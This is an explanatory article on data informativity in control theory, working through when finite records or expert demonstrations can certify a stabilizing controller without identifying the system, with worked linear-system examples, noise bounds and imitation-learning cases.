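# When finite demonstration data is informative enough to certify safe learned behavior

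## What does it mean for finite data to be informative enough?

Data informativity is a concept from control theory, the study of how to make physical systems behave as specified. A finite set of measurements is informative for a goal when a single controller achieves that goal on every system that could have produced the measurements. Such data make it possible to guarantee the outcome without identifying the real system.

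The same informativity test can apply to machines that learn their behavior from people. The data are recordings of an expert at work or human judgments of what the machine did, and the goal is for the learned behavior to be safe. This test is stricter than the one developers mostly use, which is the machine's success rate in trials.

### Systems, policies and demonstrations

A system is anything that changes over time and that someone can influence. Its state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed. An action, which control engineers call an input, is what the driver does at that moment. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. A policy, which control theorists call a controller or control law, is a rule that picks an action for each state.

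*Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy and a system together as a closed loop, in which the policy's action changes the system's state and the new state determines the next action. The closed loop is stable when deviations from the target die out, as when a car that drifts toward the edge of its lane returns to the middle.

The simplest case has one number for the state and one for the action:

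x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the action, and the target state is zero. The number a determines how much of the current state carries over, and b determines how strongly the action affects the next state. With a = 2 and no action, a deviation of 1 grows to 2, then 4, then 8. If b = 1, the policy u(t) = −1.5x(t) gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), so the deviation halves at every step.

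A demonstration records the situations an expert faced and the actions the expert took. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) describes imitation learning as training a policy on such records. Behavior cloning, the simplest form, fits the policy by ordinary supervised learning, much as one fits an image classifier to labelled pictures. Feedback data consist of judgments on behavior, such as a person marking the better of two answers from a language model.

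A test score and a certificate are different kinds of evidence about a learned policy. If a policy succeeds in 998 of 1,000 trials, that score records what happened in those trials and, under some statistical assumptions, gives a bound on the failure rate in further trials of the same sort. A certificate is a proof that the policy has a certain property if certain assumptions hold. It covers every situation within those assumptions, including untested ones. If an assumption is false, the proof guarantees nothing about the real system, but the test score is still an accurate record of the trials.

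### The definition

The definition starts from a model class M, a set of candidate systems assumed to contain the true system. The true system is unknown, but it has produced some data D. The consistent set Σ(D) contains every system in M that could have produced exactly these data. As van Waarde, Çamlıbel and Trentelman (2025) point out in *Data-based linear systems and control theory*, nobody can distinguish the true system from the others in this set from the data alone. A guarantee about the true system therefore has to hold for every system in Σ(D).

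van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, turned this into two definitions. One concerns analysis, where the question is whether the system has some property P. The data are informative for P if every system in Σ(D) has P. In symbols, with Σ(P) for the set of all systems in M that have the property:

Σ(D) ⊆ Σ(P)

The other definition concerns control, which requires choosing a policy. The data are informative for a control objective O if there is a policy K under which every system in Σ(D) meets O. The difficulty is that the same K must work for every system, so it is not enough for each system to have its own policy that meets O.

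The control version resembles robust control, an older branch of the field in which engineers start with a best-guess model, define a region of uncertainty around it, and look for a controller that works for every model in that region. In the informativity framework, the data and the model class determine the region directly, so no best guess is needed.

### One measurement, infinitely many systems

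An example from van Waarde and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. The true system is x(t+1) = u(t), which is the rule above with a = 0 and b = 1. The experimenter knows only the general form, with a and b unknown. She starts the system at x(0) = 0, applies u(0) = 1 and reads off x(1) = 1. Substituting these numbers gives

1 = a·0 + b·1

so b must be 1. About a she has learned nothing, because the experiment multiplied it by zero. The consistent set contains every pair (a, 1) with a any real number. A model with a = 500 reproduces the record as perfectly as the true one does, so no measure of fit can choose between them.

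Each of these systems can be made stable by some policy, because for a given a, the policy u = −a·x sends the state to zero in one step. Control theorists call such systems "stabilizable". Since every candidate is stabilizable, the data are informative for that property.

A policy of the form u = K·x, with K a fixed number, gives the closed loop x(t+1) = (a + K)·x(t), which is stable exactly when a + K lies strictly between −1 and 1. The same K must stabilize every candidate, but a = 1 requires K between −2 and 0, and a = −1 requires K between 0 and 2. No number satisfies both conditions, so the data are not informative for stabilization by a policy of this form. For example, K = −1 is ideal when a = 1, but when a = −1 it gives x(t+1) = −2·x(t), and a deviation of 1 becomes −2, then 4, then −8.

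Each system here therefore has a policy that works for it, but no single policy works for all of them. Control theorists encountered this gap, under the name simultaneous stabilization, long before they worked directly from data. *Solution to the Generalized Champagne Problem on Simultaneous Stabilization of Linear Systems* recounts the "Champagne Problem", which Blondel and colleagues posed for just three specific systems. Patel solved it by showing that no single controller stabilizes all three.

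The negative answer in the scalar example depends on the restriction to a fixed K. A policy with memory can learn while it acts. Starting from x = 1, it does nothing for one step, sees the state move to a, and from then on applies u = −a·x. This rule stabilizes every candidate. *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* notes that a whole family of such systems is trivial to control without noise. With noise, every feedback law fails with positive probability when the unknown number multiplies a function that grows like the fourth power of the state or faster.

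A policy that learns a while it runs may also let the state grow large before it has learned enough. If a is 500, the state jumps from 1 to 500 before the policy can correct it. If the goal were to keep the state within 10 of zero at all times, no policy could guarantee this, because the first action comes before any information about a. Whether data are informative therefore depends on which policies are allowed and what they must achieve.

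Data that fail the test for a property may leave the question open or rule the property out. The scalar system settles down without any action if a lies between −1 and 1, and the consistent set contains candidates inside and outside that range. *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls data strongly informative for a property if all consistent systems have it, which is the original definition, and weakly informative if at least one does. When data are weakly but not strongly informative, as in the scalar case, the question stays open and more data may settle it. When even weak informativity fails, the data prove that the system lacks the property. In one of the paper's examples, three recorded steps from a system with three state components leave three numbers undetermined, yet in every consistent system the input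 never reaches the first component. More recordings from the same system can only shrink the consistent set, so they cannot overturn that conclusion.

### Informativity without identification

Identification means narrowing the consistent set to a single member. In the scalar example, one more measurement is enough. From x(1) = 1, the experimenter applies u(1) = 0, reads x(2) = 0 and concludes that a = 0. Any K between −1 and 1 then works.

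For a long time, data were called informative with respect to a set of models if they sufficed to tell any two models in the set apart, a usage that Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues follow in *Identification and the information matrix*. The idea of keeping a set of consistent models came from a separate tradition, set-membership estimation, which Milanese and Vicino (1991), in *Optimal Estimation theory for dynamic systems with set membership uncertainty*, date to the late 1960s. Set-membership methods assume only a bound on the measurement error and keep every model that the bound allows, instead of computing a most probable one. In *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) trace their framework to both lines of work; the group's textbook dates the framework to 2020. Their addition was to define "informative" relative to a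 goal. Much of the data-driven control of the preceding years had relied on persistency of excitation, a rank condition strong enough to identify the system. Van Waarde and colleagues asked whether data too poor to identify the system could still yield a controller.

It can, and the mechanism is visible in a case from the 2019 paper by van Waarde and colleagues. An unstable system has two state components, x₁ and x₂, and one input. The record covers two steps: in state (1, 0) the input was −1, and in state (0.5, 1) it was −1 again. Infinitely many systems fit. They are

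x₁(t+1) = (1.5 + p)·x₁ + 0.5p·x₂ + (1 + p)·u

x₂(t+1) = (1 + q)·x₁ + (0.5 + 0.5q)·x₂ + q·u

with p and q free to take any value. Now insert the policy u = −x₁ − 0.5·x₂. All terms with p and q cancel, and every candidate turns into the same closed loop:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5·x₁ − 0.5·x₂

x₂(t+1) = x₁ + 0.5·x₂

This loop is stable, with deviations that shrink in the long run by a factor of about 0.87 per step. We can't determine p and q from the record, but we don't need them for this goal. They cancel because both recorded inputs agree with the policy. The record is therefore in effect a demonstration of the policy, and two such states are enough to determine how a linear loop behaves everywhere.

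Other goals require more informative data. Van Waarde and colleagues prove that data can certify the stability of a system without inputs only if they identify the system. Finding the controller with the lowest quadratic running cost requires essentially the same data as identification.

### What every certificate assumes

Any certificate of this type depends on three premises: the model class contains the true system, the errors in the data stay within a known bound, and the goal is stated precisely.

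Whether data are informative enough can depend on the model class. *Data-Driven Stabilization Using Prior Knowledge on Stabilizability and Controllability* (Shakouri, van Waarde and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three steps of data in which the second of two state components is always zero. In some systems consistent with these data, the second component grows on its own once disturbed and no action can affect it, so no controller stabilizes every consistent system. If the engineer knows beforehand that some controller stabilizes the true system, those systems are ruled out, and the policy u = −x₁ stabilizes all the rest. The same data become informative because the model class is smaller. By contrast, knowing that the system is controllable, meaning that actions can steer it from any state to any other, never makes stabilization possible from data that were insufficient without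 that knowledge.

A smaller model class makes proofs easier, but it may exclude the real system. If the second component actually grows by 10 percent a step, the real system still diverges, even though the proof is correct for the smaller class.

The bound on errors plays a similar part. Add an unknown disturbance w to the scalar experiment, so that 1 = a·0 + b·1 + w. If w can be anything, every value of b fits the measurement. *Robust Direct Data-Driven Control for Probabilistic Systems* (von Rohr, Likhachev and Trimpe, 2023) notes that in general, without an assumption on the disturbances, the consistent set is the entire model class and the data cannot be informative. If the size of w is assumed to be at most 0.1, b has to lie between 0.9 and 1.1. But if the actual disturbance was 0.3, the true b is 0.7, and the consistent set excludes the true system. A false assumption can sometimes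 be detected because no candidate fits the data, but here every b from 0.9 to 1.1 fits, so the data don't reveal that the bound is wrong.

The goal "stable" has an exact but narrow meaning. The policy that let the state jump to 500 before correcting it was stabilizing, even though it allowed that jump. Goals like "drive safely" or "be helpful" cannot be used in the definition until someone specifies which closed loops meet them.

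### Candidates other than dynamics

The candidates in the definition need not be physical systems. They can be experts, or pairs of an expert and the dynamics that expert faced. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) builds its main proof on two such pairs. Each expert stabilizes the system in its own pair but not the other, and the learner has too little data to tell which pair is real. Both systems are stable if left alone, so a policy that does nothing would achieve stability in either case, but it would imitate either expert poorly. No single policy both imitates the expert well in the demonstrated situations and keeps the system stable whichever pair is real. The data are therefore informative for stability alone, but not for stability combined with faithful imitation.

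The candidates can also be reward functions, which give outcomes numerical scores that represent what a person wants. For example, suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the only feedback is that the person prefers A to B. Ignoring ties, three rankings fit this feedback: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. The feedback is informative if the goal is to avoid the worst answer, because A is not last in any of them. It is not informative if the goal is to give the best answer, which is A in two of the rankings and C in the third.

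## How much data certifies a controller for a linear system?

For linear systems, control theorists have worked out exactly which records are informative for which goals. A linear system with n state components and m inputs follows the rule

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

where x(t) is a column of n numbers and u(t) a column of m numbers. The matrices A (n by n) and B (n by m) are unknown. An experiment of T steps produces T transitions, each made up of a state, the input applied in that state, and the state that followed. The engineer collects them in three matrices with one column per transition:

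X₋ = [x(0) x(1) … x(T−1)]

U₋ = [u(0) u(1) … u(T−1)]

X₊ = [x(1) x(2) … x(T)]

If the measurements are exact, the consistent set consists of all pairs (A, B) that satisfy X₊ = A·X₋ + B·U₋. The transitions can also come from several runs, as van Waarde and colleagues point out in their 2023 survey.

### Enough data to identify the system

Each row of A, together with the matching row of B, contains n + m unknown numbers, and each transition supplies one linear equation for them. Identifying A and B therefore takes at least n + m transitions. They can be identified if and only if the matrix formed by stacking X₋ on top of U₋ has rank n + m, meaning that n + m of its columns are linearly independent.

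An engineer can check this rank after the experiment. Guaranteeing it beforehand requires inputs that vary enough, a requirement formalized as persistency of excitation. Each run of k successive inputs forms one column of a matrix. The input sequence is persistently exciting of order k if this matrix has full row rank, which means that no row is a linear combination of the others. A constant input fails for any k above 1 because all the columns are the same.

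In 2005, Jan Willems and coworkers proved the result that connects the two conditions, now called Willems' fundamental lemma. It implies that if the system is controllable and the input is persistently exciting of order n + 1, the stacked matrix has rank n + m whatever the initial state. The lemma also shows that a sufficiently exciting record can replace a model, because every trajectory of the system up to a certain length is a weighted sum of pieces of the record.

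The advance guarantee requires a longer experiment. Persistency of excitation of order n + 1 takes at least nm + n + m steps, because the matrix of input runs needs at least as many columns as rows. A system with two state components and one input needs five steps, and the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 are sufficient. A system with ten state components and three inputs needs at least 43 steps, although 13 well-chosen transitions could identify it.

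Long experiments are a problem when the system is unstable. A deviation that doubles at every step grows by a factor of almost nine trillion in 43 steps. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (De Persis and Tesi, 2020) notes that engineers can at least use the lemma to compute in advance how long the system must run without control. For large or strongly unstable systems, the paper suggests adding an exciting signal on top of a controller that already stabilizes the system, if one is known.

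### The stabilization theorem

Stabilization requires less data. A right inverse of X₋ is a matrix G for which X₋·G is the identity matrix. One exists exactly when X₋ has full row rank, meaning that the recorded states span all n dimensions. A matrix is stable if all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, so that repeated multiplication by it shrinks every state toward zero. In their 2019 paper, van Waarde and colleagues prove that the data are informative for stabilization by a policy u = K·x if and only if X₋ has a right inverse G that makes X₊·G stable. For any such G, the choice K = U₋·G stabilizes every system consistent with the data, and every K that does so has this form.

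One direction of the proof takes a single line. For every consistent pair (A, B),

X₊·G = (A·X₋ + B·U₋)·G = A + B·K

and A + B·K is the closed loop. The reason is superposition. The first column of G contains weights that combine the recorded states into the state (1, 0, …, 0). Since the system is linear, the same weights applied to the recorded inputs and next states give another valid transition. G therefore assembles, from pieces of the record, a demonstration of K in n independent states.

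For the other direction, suppose that some K stabilizes every consistent system, and take two consistent systems, (A, B) and (A + A₀, B + B₀). Because the data equation is linear, (A + α·A₀, B + α·B₀) is also consistent for every real α. Its closed loop is F + α·F₀, where F = A + B·K and F₀ = A₀ + B₀·K. If there is only one state component, stability requires F + α·F₀ to stay between −1 and 1 for every α, so F₀ must be zero.

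With several components, F₀ might be a nonzero matrix whose eigenvalues are all zero. To rule this out, van Waarde and colleagues multiply A₀ and B₀ on the left by F₀ᵀ, which gives another possible difference between consistent systems. The closed-loop part of this difference is F₀ᵀF₀, which must also have only zero eigenvalues. F₀ᵀF₀ is symmetric, and the only symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all zero is the zero matrix, so F₀ᵀF₀ is zero and therefore F₀ is too.

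Exact data can thus certify a linear policy only if they fully determine its closed loop, but they need not determine A and B. This is also why the recorded states must span all dimensions. If they miss a direction, the systems that fit the data differ arbitrarily in how a deviation in that direction develops, and no K can cancel the difference.

### A condition a computer can check

When T is larger than n, X₋ has infinitely many right inverses G. Some may make X₊·G stable and others not, and the theorem gives no method for finding one that does. Solving a linear matrix inequality provides a method. The inequality requires a symmetric matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. Standard software can decide whether a solution exists.

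The inequality comes from a classical test by Lyapunov: a matrix F is stable exactly when there is a positive definite P for which P − F·P·Fᵀ is also positive definite. (The superscript T marks the transpose.) Put F = X₊·G and define a new unknown Θ = G·P. Then X₋·Θ = P, and a standard rearrangement gives the conditions that X₋·Θ is symmetric and that the block matrix

[ X₋·Θ  X₊·Θ ]

[ (X₊·Θ)ᵀ  X₋·Θ ]

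is positive definite. The data are informative for stabilization exactly when such a Θ exists, and the controller is K = U₋·Θ·(X₋·Θ)⁻¹. De Persis and Tesi had derived the same inequality under the assumption that the input is persistently exciting. Van Waarde and colleagues showed that the assumption is unnecessary.

Finding Θ may require a solver, but checking it takes only matrix multiplication and a test for positive eigenvalues. Someone who distrusts the solver can therefore verify the certificate.

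### Two transitions that certify a controller

With a semicolon between rows, the true system in the two-state example from the previous section is

A = [1.5 0; 1 0.5], B = [1; 0]

where A has the unstable eigenvalue 1.5. The two recorded steps give

X₋ = [1 0.5; 0 1], X₊ = [0.5 −0.25; 1 1], U₋ = [−1 −1]

Identification would need rank 3, and two columns cannot have rank 3. But X₋ is square and invertible, so it has exactly one right inverse, G = [1 −0.5; 0 1]. Multiplying out gives

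X₊·G = [0.5 −0.5; 1 0.5]

K = U₋·G = [−1 −0.5]

The eigenvalues of X₊·G are 0.5 ± 0.71i, and their magnitude of 0.87 is the long-run shrinking factor given earlier.

The survey gives Θ = [1 −1; 0 2] as a solution to the matrix inequality. Then P = X₋·Θ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, and P − F·P·Fᵀ is diagonal with entries 0.25 and 0.5, all positive. In this certificate, the quantity x₁² + x₂²/2 measures how far the state is from zero, and the controller reduces it by exactly a quarter at every step. If the state starts at (1, 0), for example, this quantity falls from 1 to 0.75 after one step.

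That holds for every consistent system, and these systems differ greatly. One has B = [0; 0], so the input has no effect, and its A is the stable matrix [0.5 −0.5; 1 0.5]. Another has A = [11.5 5; 1 0.5] and B = [11; 0], which makes it far more unstable and far more sensitive to the input than the true system. We can therefore prove that this controller works even though we cannot determine from the record whether the system needs one.

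The certificate covers only this one gain. The gain [−1.2 −0.5] would also stabilize the true system, but it makes some other systems consistent with the data unstable, so these data can't justify using it. A third transition would identify the system if its input differed from what K prescribes in that state, but any number of transitions that follow K would add nothing. A record made under one fixed linear policy, such as a perfectly consistent expert's, never identifies the system, because the rows of U₋ are then linear combinations of the rows of X₋.

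### Different goals need different data

The same two transitions are not informative for controllability, since the input has no effect in one consistent system. Another record of two transitions is informative for controllability but not for stabilization. Suppose a system with two state components and one input starts in (0, 0), moves to (1, 0) under input 1, and then moves to (0, 1) under input 0. The input moves the first component, which in turn moves the second, so every consistent system is controllable. But neither transition starts from a state with a nonzero second component, so X₋ lacks full row rank and no single K stabilizes all consistent systems. Van Waarde and colleagues show that, in general, data are informative for controllability exactly when X₊ − λ·X₋ has rank n for every complex number λ.

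Optimal control needs more information than either record provides. The linear quadratic regulator is the policy that brings the state to zero at the lowest total cost, where the cost of each step is xᵀ·Q·x + uᵀ·R·u. The matrix Q weights deviations of the state from zero, and R weights use of the input. Data are informative for this goal if a single K is optimal for every system consistent with them.

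The two-transition record shows why this is demanding. For the consistent system whose input has no effect, the optimal policy is zero input, because any other input adds cost without affecting the state. The true system is unstable and diverges under zero input, so no policy is optimal for both. The record does determine the cost of K = [−1 −0.5], since all candidate systems have the same closed loop under K. With a cost of x₁² + x₂² + u² per step, the total from (1, 0) is about 9.1. To know whether another policy would have a lower cost, the engineer needs to know the effect of other inputs.

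Van Waarde and colleagues prove this in general. If K is optimal for all consistent systems, they all share one closed loop M and one matrix P that gives the total cost from each state. For any difference (A₀, B₀) between two consistent systems, the equations for optimality then require A₀ᵀ·P·M = 0 and B₀ᵀ·P·M = 0. Multiplying A₀ and B₀ from the left by any matrix gives another possible difference, which must satisfy the same equations. So either there are no differences and the data identify the system, or P·M is zero. In the second, degenerate case, the system is stable without control, every state costs nothing after the first step, and the best input is always zero, whatever B is.

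### How few transitions can suffice?

Stabilization takes at least n transitions because X₋ needs rank n, compared with n + m for identification. Werner and Peherstorfer (2022), in *On the sample complexity of stabilizing linear dynamical systems from data*, proved that for every stabilizable linear system, there are n transitions from which one can construct a stabilizing controller. With n − 1 or fewer, no controller stabilizes every system that could have produced the data.

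In this result, n is the intrinsic dimension of the system, which can be much smaller than the number of recorded state components. A simulated flow may have thousands of state components while its trajectories stay in a subspace of far fewer dimensions. The method projects the data onto this subspace, finds a controller there and maps it back to the full state space. The guarantee covers systems that are consistent with the data and whose trajectories stay in the same subspace, so the subspace becomes part of the assumed model class.

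In a small test, Werner and Peherstorfer used a system with five recorded components, intrinsic dimension three and two inputs. Because the system started at zero, the first recorded state added nothing to the rank, so they needed four transitions instead of three. Identifying a reduced model would have taken at least five. The controller built from the four transitions stabilized the system. When they instead fitted a model to the same transitions, the model had no unstable part, and the controller designed for it did nothing.

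A larger test used a linearized flow behind a cylinder, with 6,618 state components and six inputs. The first 180 samples were used to find a 123-dimensional subspace that approximately contained the trajectories. Restarting the system from chosen states in this subspace gave better-conditioned data, and 125 such samples produced a stabilizing controller. Identifying the system in the same subspace would have needed 129. Most of the saving therefore came from reducing 6,618 dimensions to 123. Avoiding identification saved only four samples, and in general it can save at most as many samples as there are inputs. Because the subspace was only approximate, the successful simulation supports the method but does not certify the controller for the full flow.

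The theorem guarantees that n suitable transitions exist, but an engineer still has to find them. *An adaptive data sampling strategy for stabilizing dynamical systems via controller inference*, a later paper by Werner and Peherstorfer (2025), addresses this problem. If all inputs are zero and the system is unstable, no amount of data is informative for stabilization, because the data contain only examples of doing nothing. If the inputs come from a stabilizing controller, n independent states are enough, but an engineer who already had such a controller would not need the data.

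Their algorithm avoids this circularity by working in stages. It begins with random inputs, infers a controller for the small subspace visited so far, and uses that controller to choose the next input. Each new state can enlarge the subspace, and the algorithm then updates the controller. If every transition adds independent information and the states stay close enough to the target for a linear description to hold, the algorithm needs at most n + m steps. It needs only n steps if the previous controller already stabilizes the enlarged subspace, but it may not do so when the added direction introduces an instability.

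In simulations of a nonlinear version of the cylinder flow, the algorithm found a stabilizing controller after 10 queries to the system. With random inputs, the same inference method needed 120 queries over several runs or 250 in a single run. For a model of the Brazilian power network with 7,135 state components, 20 queries were enough, while random inputs failed within a limit of 300. The proof applies only once the subspace contains all trajectories near the target. Ten samples span at most ten dimensions, and the earlier study used 123 for the linearized flow, so the proof does not cover the 10-query result.

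### When the measurements include noise

With an unknown disturbance w at every step, the rule becomes

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

The consistent set is now a region, which contains every system that explains the record with disturbances within the assumed bound.

In the scalar system x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t), suppose only a is unknown. An experimenter starts at x(0) = 1, applies u(0) = 0 and measures x(1) = 1.2, so a = 1.2 − w(0). If the disturbance is at most 0.3 in size, a lies in [0.9, 1.5]. A policy u = K·x stabilizes all these systems if a + K is between −1 and 1 for every a in that interval, which is true for any K between −1.9 and −0.5. With K = −1.2, the closed-loop factor a + K lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

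If the disturbance can be as large as 1.2, a lies in [0, 2.4]. The lower end requires K > −1 and the upper end requires K < −1.4, so no gain works. A single K can work for every possible a only if the interval is narrower than 2, which here requires a disturbance bound below 1. The experimenter could also start further from zero. At x(0) = 10, a disturbance bound of 1.2 leaves an uncertainty of only 0.12 on either side of the estimate of a, so one gain is enough again.

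With more unknowns, it is impossible to check every system in the region one by one. The 2023 survey instead describes the noise with a quadratic inequality, such as a limit on the total energy of the disturbances. The consistent pairs (A, B) are then the solutions of another quadratic inequality, N ≥ 0, which depends on the data and the noise bound. The Lyapunov condition, that P − (A + B·K)·P·(A + B·K)ᵀ be positive definite, is also quadratic in A and B and can be written as M > 0. The remaining task is to check whether every solution of N ≥ 0 also satisfies M > 0.

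The S-lemma, a classical result by Yakubovich, answers this question for ordinary quadratic functions, and van Waarde and colleagues use a version for matrices. In the scalar example, a noise bound of 0.3 gives N = 0.09 − (a − 1.2)², and K = −1.2 gives M = 1 − (a − 1.2)². Then M − N = 0.91 for every a, so M is at least 0.91 wherever N is at least zero, and we don't have to check the infinitely many possible systems one by one.

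The general method is to find a multiplier α ≥ 0 that keeps M − α·N positive, which proves the claim. Under mild conditions, the S-lemma guarantees that such a multiplier exists whenever the claim is true. For the noise bound of 1.2, N = 1.44 − (a − 1.2)². For any K, an α below 1 fails when a is very large, and an α of 1 or more fails at a = 1.2. No certificate exists, which agrees with the direct calculation.

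For matrices, K and P are also unknown, and the condition contains products of them. Replacing K·P with a new unknown L and rearranging turns the condition into a linear matrix inequality. A solver returns P and L, and the controller is K = L·P⁻¹. With n state components and m inputs, the inequality has 3n + m rows regardless of how long the experiment was, so two state components and one input give a 7-by-7 problem. De Persis and Tesi had earlier given a condition for noisy data that was sufficient but not shown to be necessary.

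If the solver finds no solution, a suitable controller may still exist. The test is exact for quadratic stabilization, in which one K and one P must work for the whole region. Steentjes, Lazar and Van den Hof (2022) point out in *Informativity conditions for data-driven control based on input-state data* that one K may stabilize every consistent system even when no single P works for all of them.

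The engineer's description of the noise can also lose information. Suppose the scalar experiment is repeated from x(0) = 1 with u(0) = 0 and now gives x(1) = 0.8. With a limit of 0.3 on each disturbance, a must lie in both [0.9, 1.5] and [0.5, 1.1], and so in [0.9, 1.1]. Replacing the two limits with a single limit of 0.18 on the disturbances' combined energy widens this interval to about [0.78, 1.22]. A certificate based on the energy limit is still valid, but some informative records will fail the test.

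Gaussian noise has no largest possible value, but engineers can choose a bound that it satisfies with a given probability, say 95 percent. The guarantee then holds with at least that probability. Whether the bound is certain or probabilistic, it has to cover every disturbance in the recorded data, including any deliberate alteration.

A controller can be certified without identifying the system even when the data are noisy. Steentjes and colleagues give an example with four transitions from a scalar system with a = 1.5 and b = 1, both unknown to the engineer. The states were 0, 1.2, 3, 4.1 and 4.25, and the inputs were 1, 1, −0.5 and −2. They limited how strongly the disturbances could correlate with the inputs, rather than limiting each disturbance. The pairs (a, b) consistent with the data and this limit form an infinitely long strip, which includes systems where b is negative and the input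 pushes the state the opposite way. The gain K = −0.7353 still keeps a + b·K between 0.688 and 0.806 for every pair in the strip.

The controller from the two-state example also tolerates noise. If the two recorded transitions contained unknown disturbances, written as the columns of a matrix W, the closed loop would differ from the computed one by W·X₋⁻¹. For disturbances of length at most 0.05, this changes the shrinking factor by at most 0.12 when the state's size is measured by √(x₁² + x₂²/2). The factor was 0.87, so it is still at most 0.99, and K = [−1 −0.5] stabilizes every system consistent with the data. Later disturbances will keep pushing the state away from zero, but their effects stay bounded as long as the disturbances do.

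## When are an expert's demonstrations informative, given that experts do not explore?

Control engineers choose an experiment's inputs to make the data informative, whereas an expert is trying to do the task. A good driver corrects each drift in much the same way and does not jerk the wheel to find out how the car would react. Demonstrations are therefore closed-loop data, meaning that the expert's policy picks every recorded action, so the data show only what happens under that policy.

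### Copying without improvement: a derivation

Suppose an expert always plays u = K·x with a fixed gain K, and the learner knows neither K nor the system matrices A and B. A short derivation applies the stabilization theorem of van Waarde and colleagues to this case, although the theorem is not stated in terms of experts.

Every recorded action follows the expert's policy, so U₋ = K·X₋. The stacked matrix of states and inputs therefore has rank at most n, which is too low to identify the system, but the data may still be enough to certify a controller.

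For stabilization, the theorem requires a right inverse G of X₋ that makes X₊·G stable. With expert data, every right inverse gives

X₊·G = (A + B·K)·X₋·G = A + B·K

U₋·G = K·X₋·G = K

Every choice of G gives the expert's own closed loop and gain. The demonstrations are therefore informative for stabilization exactly when the visited states span all n dimensions and the expert stabilizes the system. The learner can verify that the expert does so by computing X₊·G from the recorded data and checking its eigenvalues.

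K is also the only gain that such data can certify. The expert's closed loop is F = A + B·K. If the visited states span the state space, the systems consistent with the data are all pairs (F − B′·K, B′), where B′ can be any n-by-m matrix, so the demonstrations contain no information about B. Under any other gain K′, the closed loop would be F + B′·(K′ − K), and some choice of B′ makes it unstable. For example, if B′ is a large positive multiple of (K′ − K)ᵀ, the eigenvalues of the closed loop add up to more than n, so at least one of them has magnitude above 1.

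A scalar example shows how the lack of exploration limits a learner. Suppose the true system is x(t+1) = 2·x(t) + u(t), and a cautious expert plays u = −1.1x, which reduces a deviation by only 10 percent per step. The policy u = −1.5x would halve the deviation at each step. But the system x(t+1) = 7.5·x(t) + 6·u(t) would produce the same demonstrations, and under that system u = −1.5x turns a deviation of 1 into −1.5, then 2.25. A learner that has only these demonstrations cannot tell the two systems apart, so it can justify copying the expert but not trying to improve on it.

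Nor can the learner prove that an expert is optimal, because that requires identification unless the best policy is to do nothing.

### An expert who never leaves one axis

The visited states can fail to span the state space even when the expert performs perfectly. Take

A = [1.5 0; 0 0.5], B = [1; 0], K = [−1 0]

Under this policy every deviation halves at each step. If the system starts at (1, 0), three steps give

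X₋ = [1 0.5 0.25; 0 0 0], U₋ = [−1 −0.5 −0.25]

The second state component is always zero, so the second column of A has no effect on the record and could be anything. One system consistent with the record has the true B and the true first column of A, but its second column is (0, 2). In that system the second component doubles at every step and no action affects it, so no controller can stabilize the system. The learner therefore cannot certify any controller from this record, not even K, which stabilizes the true system. More steps would not help, because they would only add points on the same axis.

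In a similar example by Shakouri and colleagues, knowing beforehand that some controller stabilizes the true system was enough. That knowledge isn't enough here, because the expert's consistency also leaves B undetermined. Two of the remaining candidates have B = [0; 1], with A = [0.5 0; 1 2] or A = [0.5 0; 1 −2]. Each can be stabilized, but not by the same gain, because the first needs a gain on x₂ between −3 and −1 and the second needs one between 1 and 3.

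Starting the expert at (1, 1) would not help either. This closed loop shrinks all directions at the same rate, so each run stays on the line through its starting point. The learner needs two runs, such as one step from (1, 0) and one from (0, 1). Then X₋ is the identity matrix, X₊ is half the identity, and the data certify K. In general, an expert who returns the state to zero in one step shows only one direction per run, so the learner needs n runs.

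Xia, Li and Mou (2026), in *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas*, show the same gap in a model of a plasma with two unstable wave patterns. Their expert applies a field that cancels the plasma's own electric field. When the initial disturbance contains only one of the two patterns, the other never appears in the demonstrations. Xia and colleagues construct a policy that matches the expert on the demonstrated pattern but adds a tiny constant error to the other and does not correct it. The error doubles roughly every 2.7 time units until it is no longer small. For linear systems with finitely many state components, they prove that a sufficiently accurate copy of the expert remains stable if the expert's states vary in all directions.

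### What can replace exploration?

Human experts rarely repeat themselves exactly, and their slips can act as experiments. Suppose the expert who made the two one-step runs returns to (1, 0) and plays −0.9 instead of −1, so the next state is (0.6, 0) instead of (0.5, 0). Changing the action by 0.1 moved the first component by 0.1 and did not change the second, so B must be [1; 0]. The record now identifies the system, and the learner can certify other gains too, such as [−1.5 0], which removes a deviation in the first component in one step.

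But the slip has to be large compared with the disturbances. If an unknown disturbance of up to 0.05 acts on each component at every step, the same three transitions are consistent with any value between 0 and 2 for the first entry of B.

Slips are unnecessary if B is already known, as when an engineer knows how the motors act on a machine but not the rest of its dynamics. Lin and Huang (2026) show in *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* that the data then identify A if X₋ has rank n, whatever policy produced the actions.

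In their example, the system has A = [1 0; 0 0] and B = [1; 1], and the demonstrator destabilizes it by applying u = x₁, so the first component of the state grows from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. If B is unknown, these data certify no stabilizing feedback gain, because the only closed loop they determine is unstable. If B is known, the learner can recover A and improve on the demonstrator by certifying u = −0.5x₁, which halves the first component at every step and is optimal for a cost of x₁² + x₂² + u² per step. Lin and Huang prove that X₋ must have full row rank even when B is known, so the one-axis record remains uninformative.

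A learner that controls the system can also explore, but exploring increases its control cost. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) measures this increase as regret, the expected extra cost compared with a controller that knows the true system. The learner starts from a nominal model close to the true system. Some changes to the system matrices A and B leave the closed loop under the optimal policy unchanged, so a learner that always follows this policy cannot detect them.

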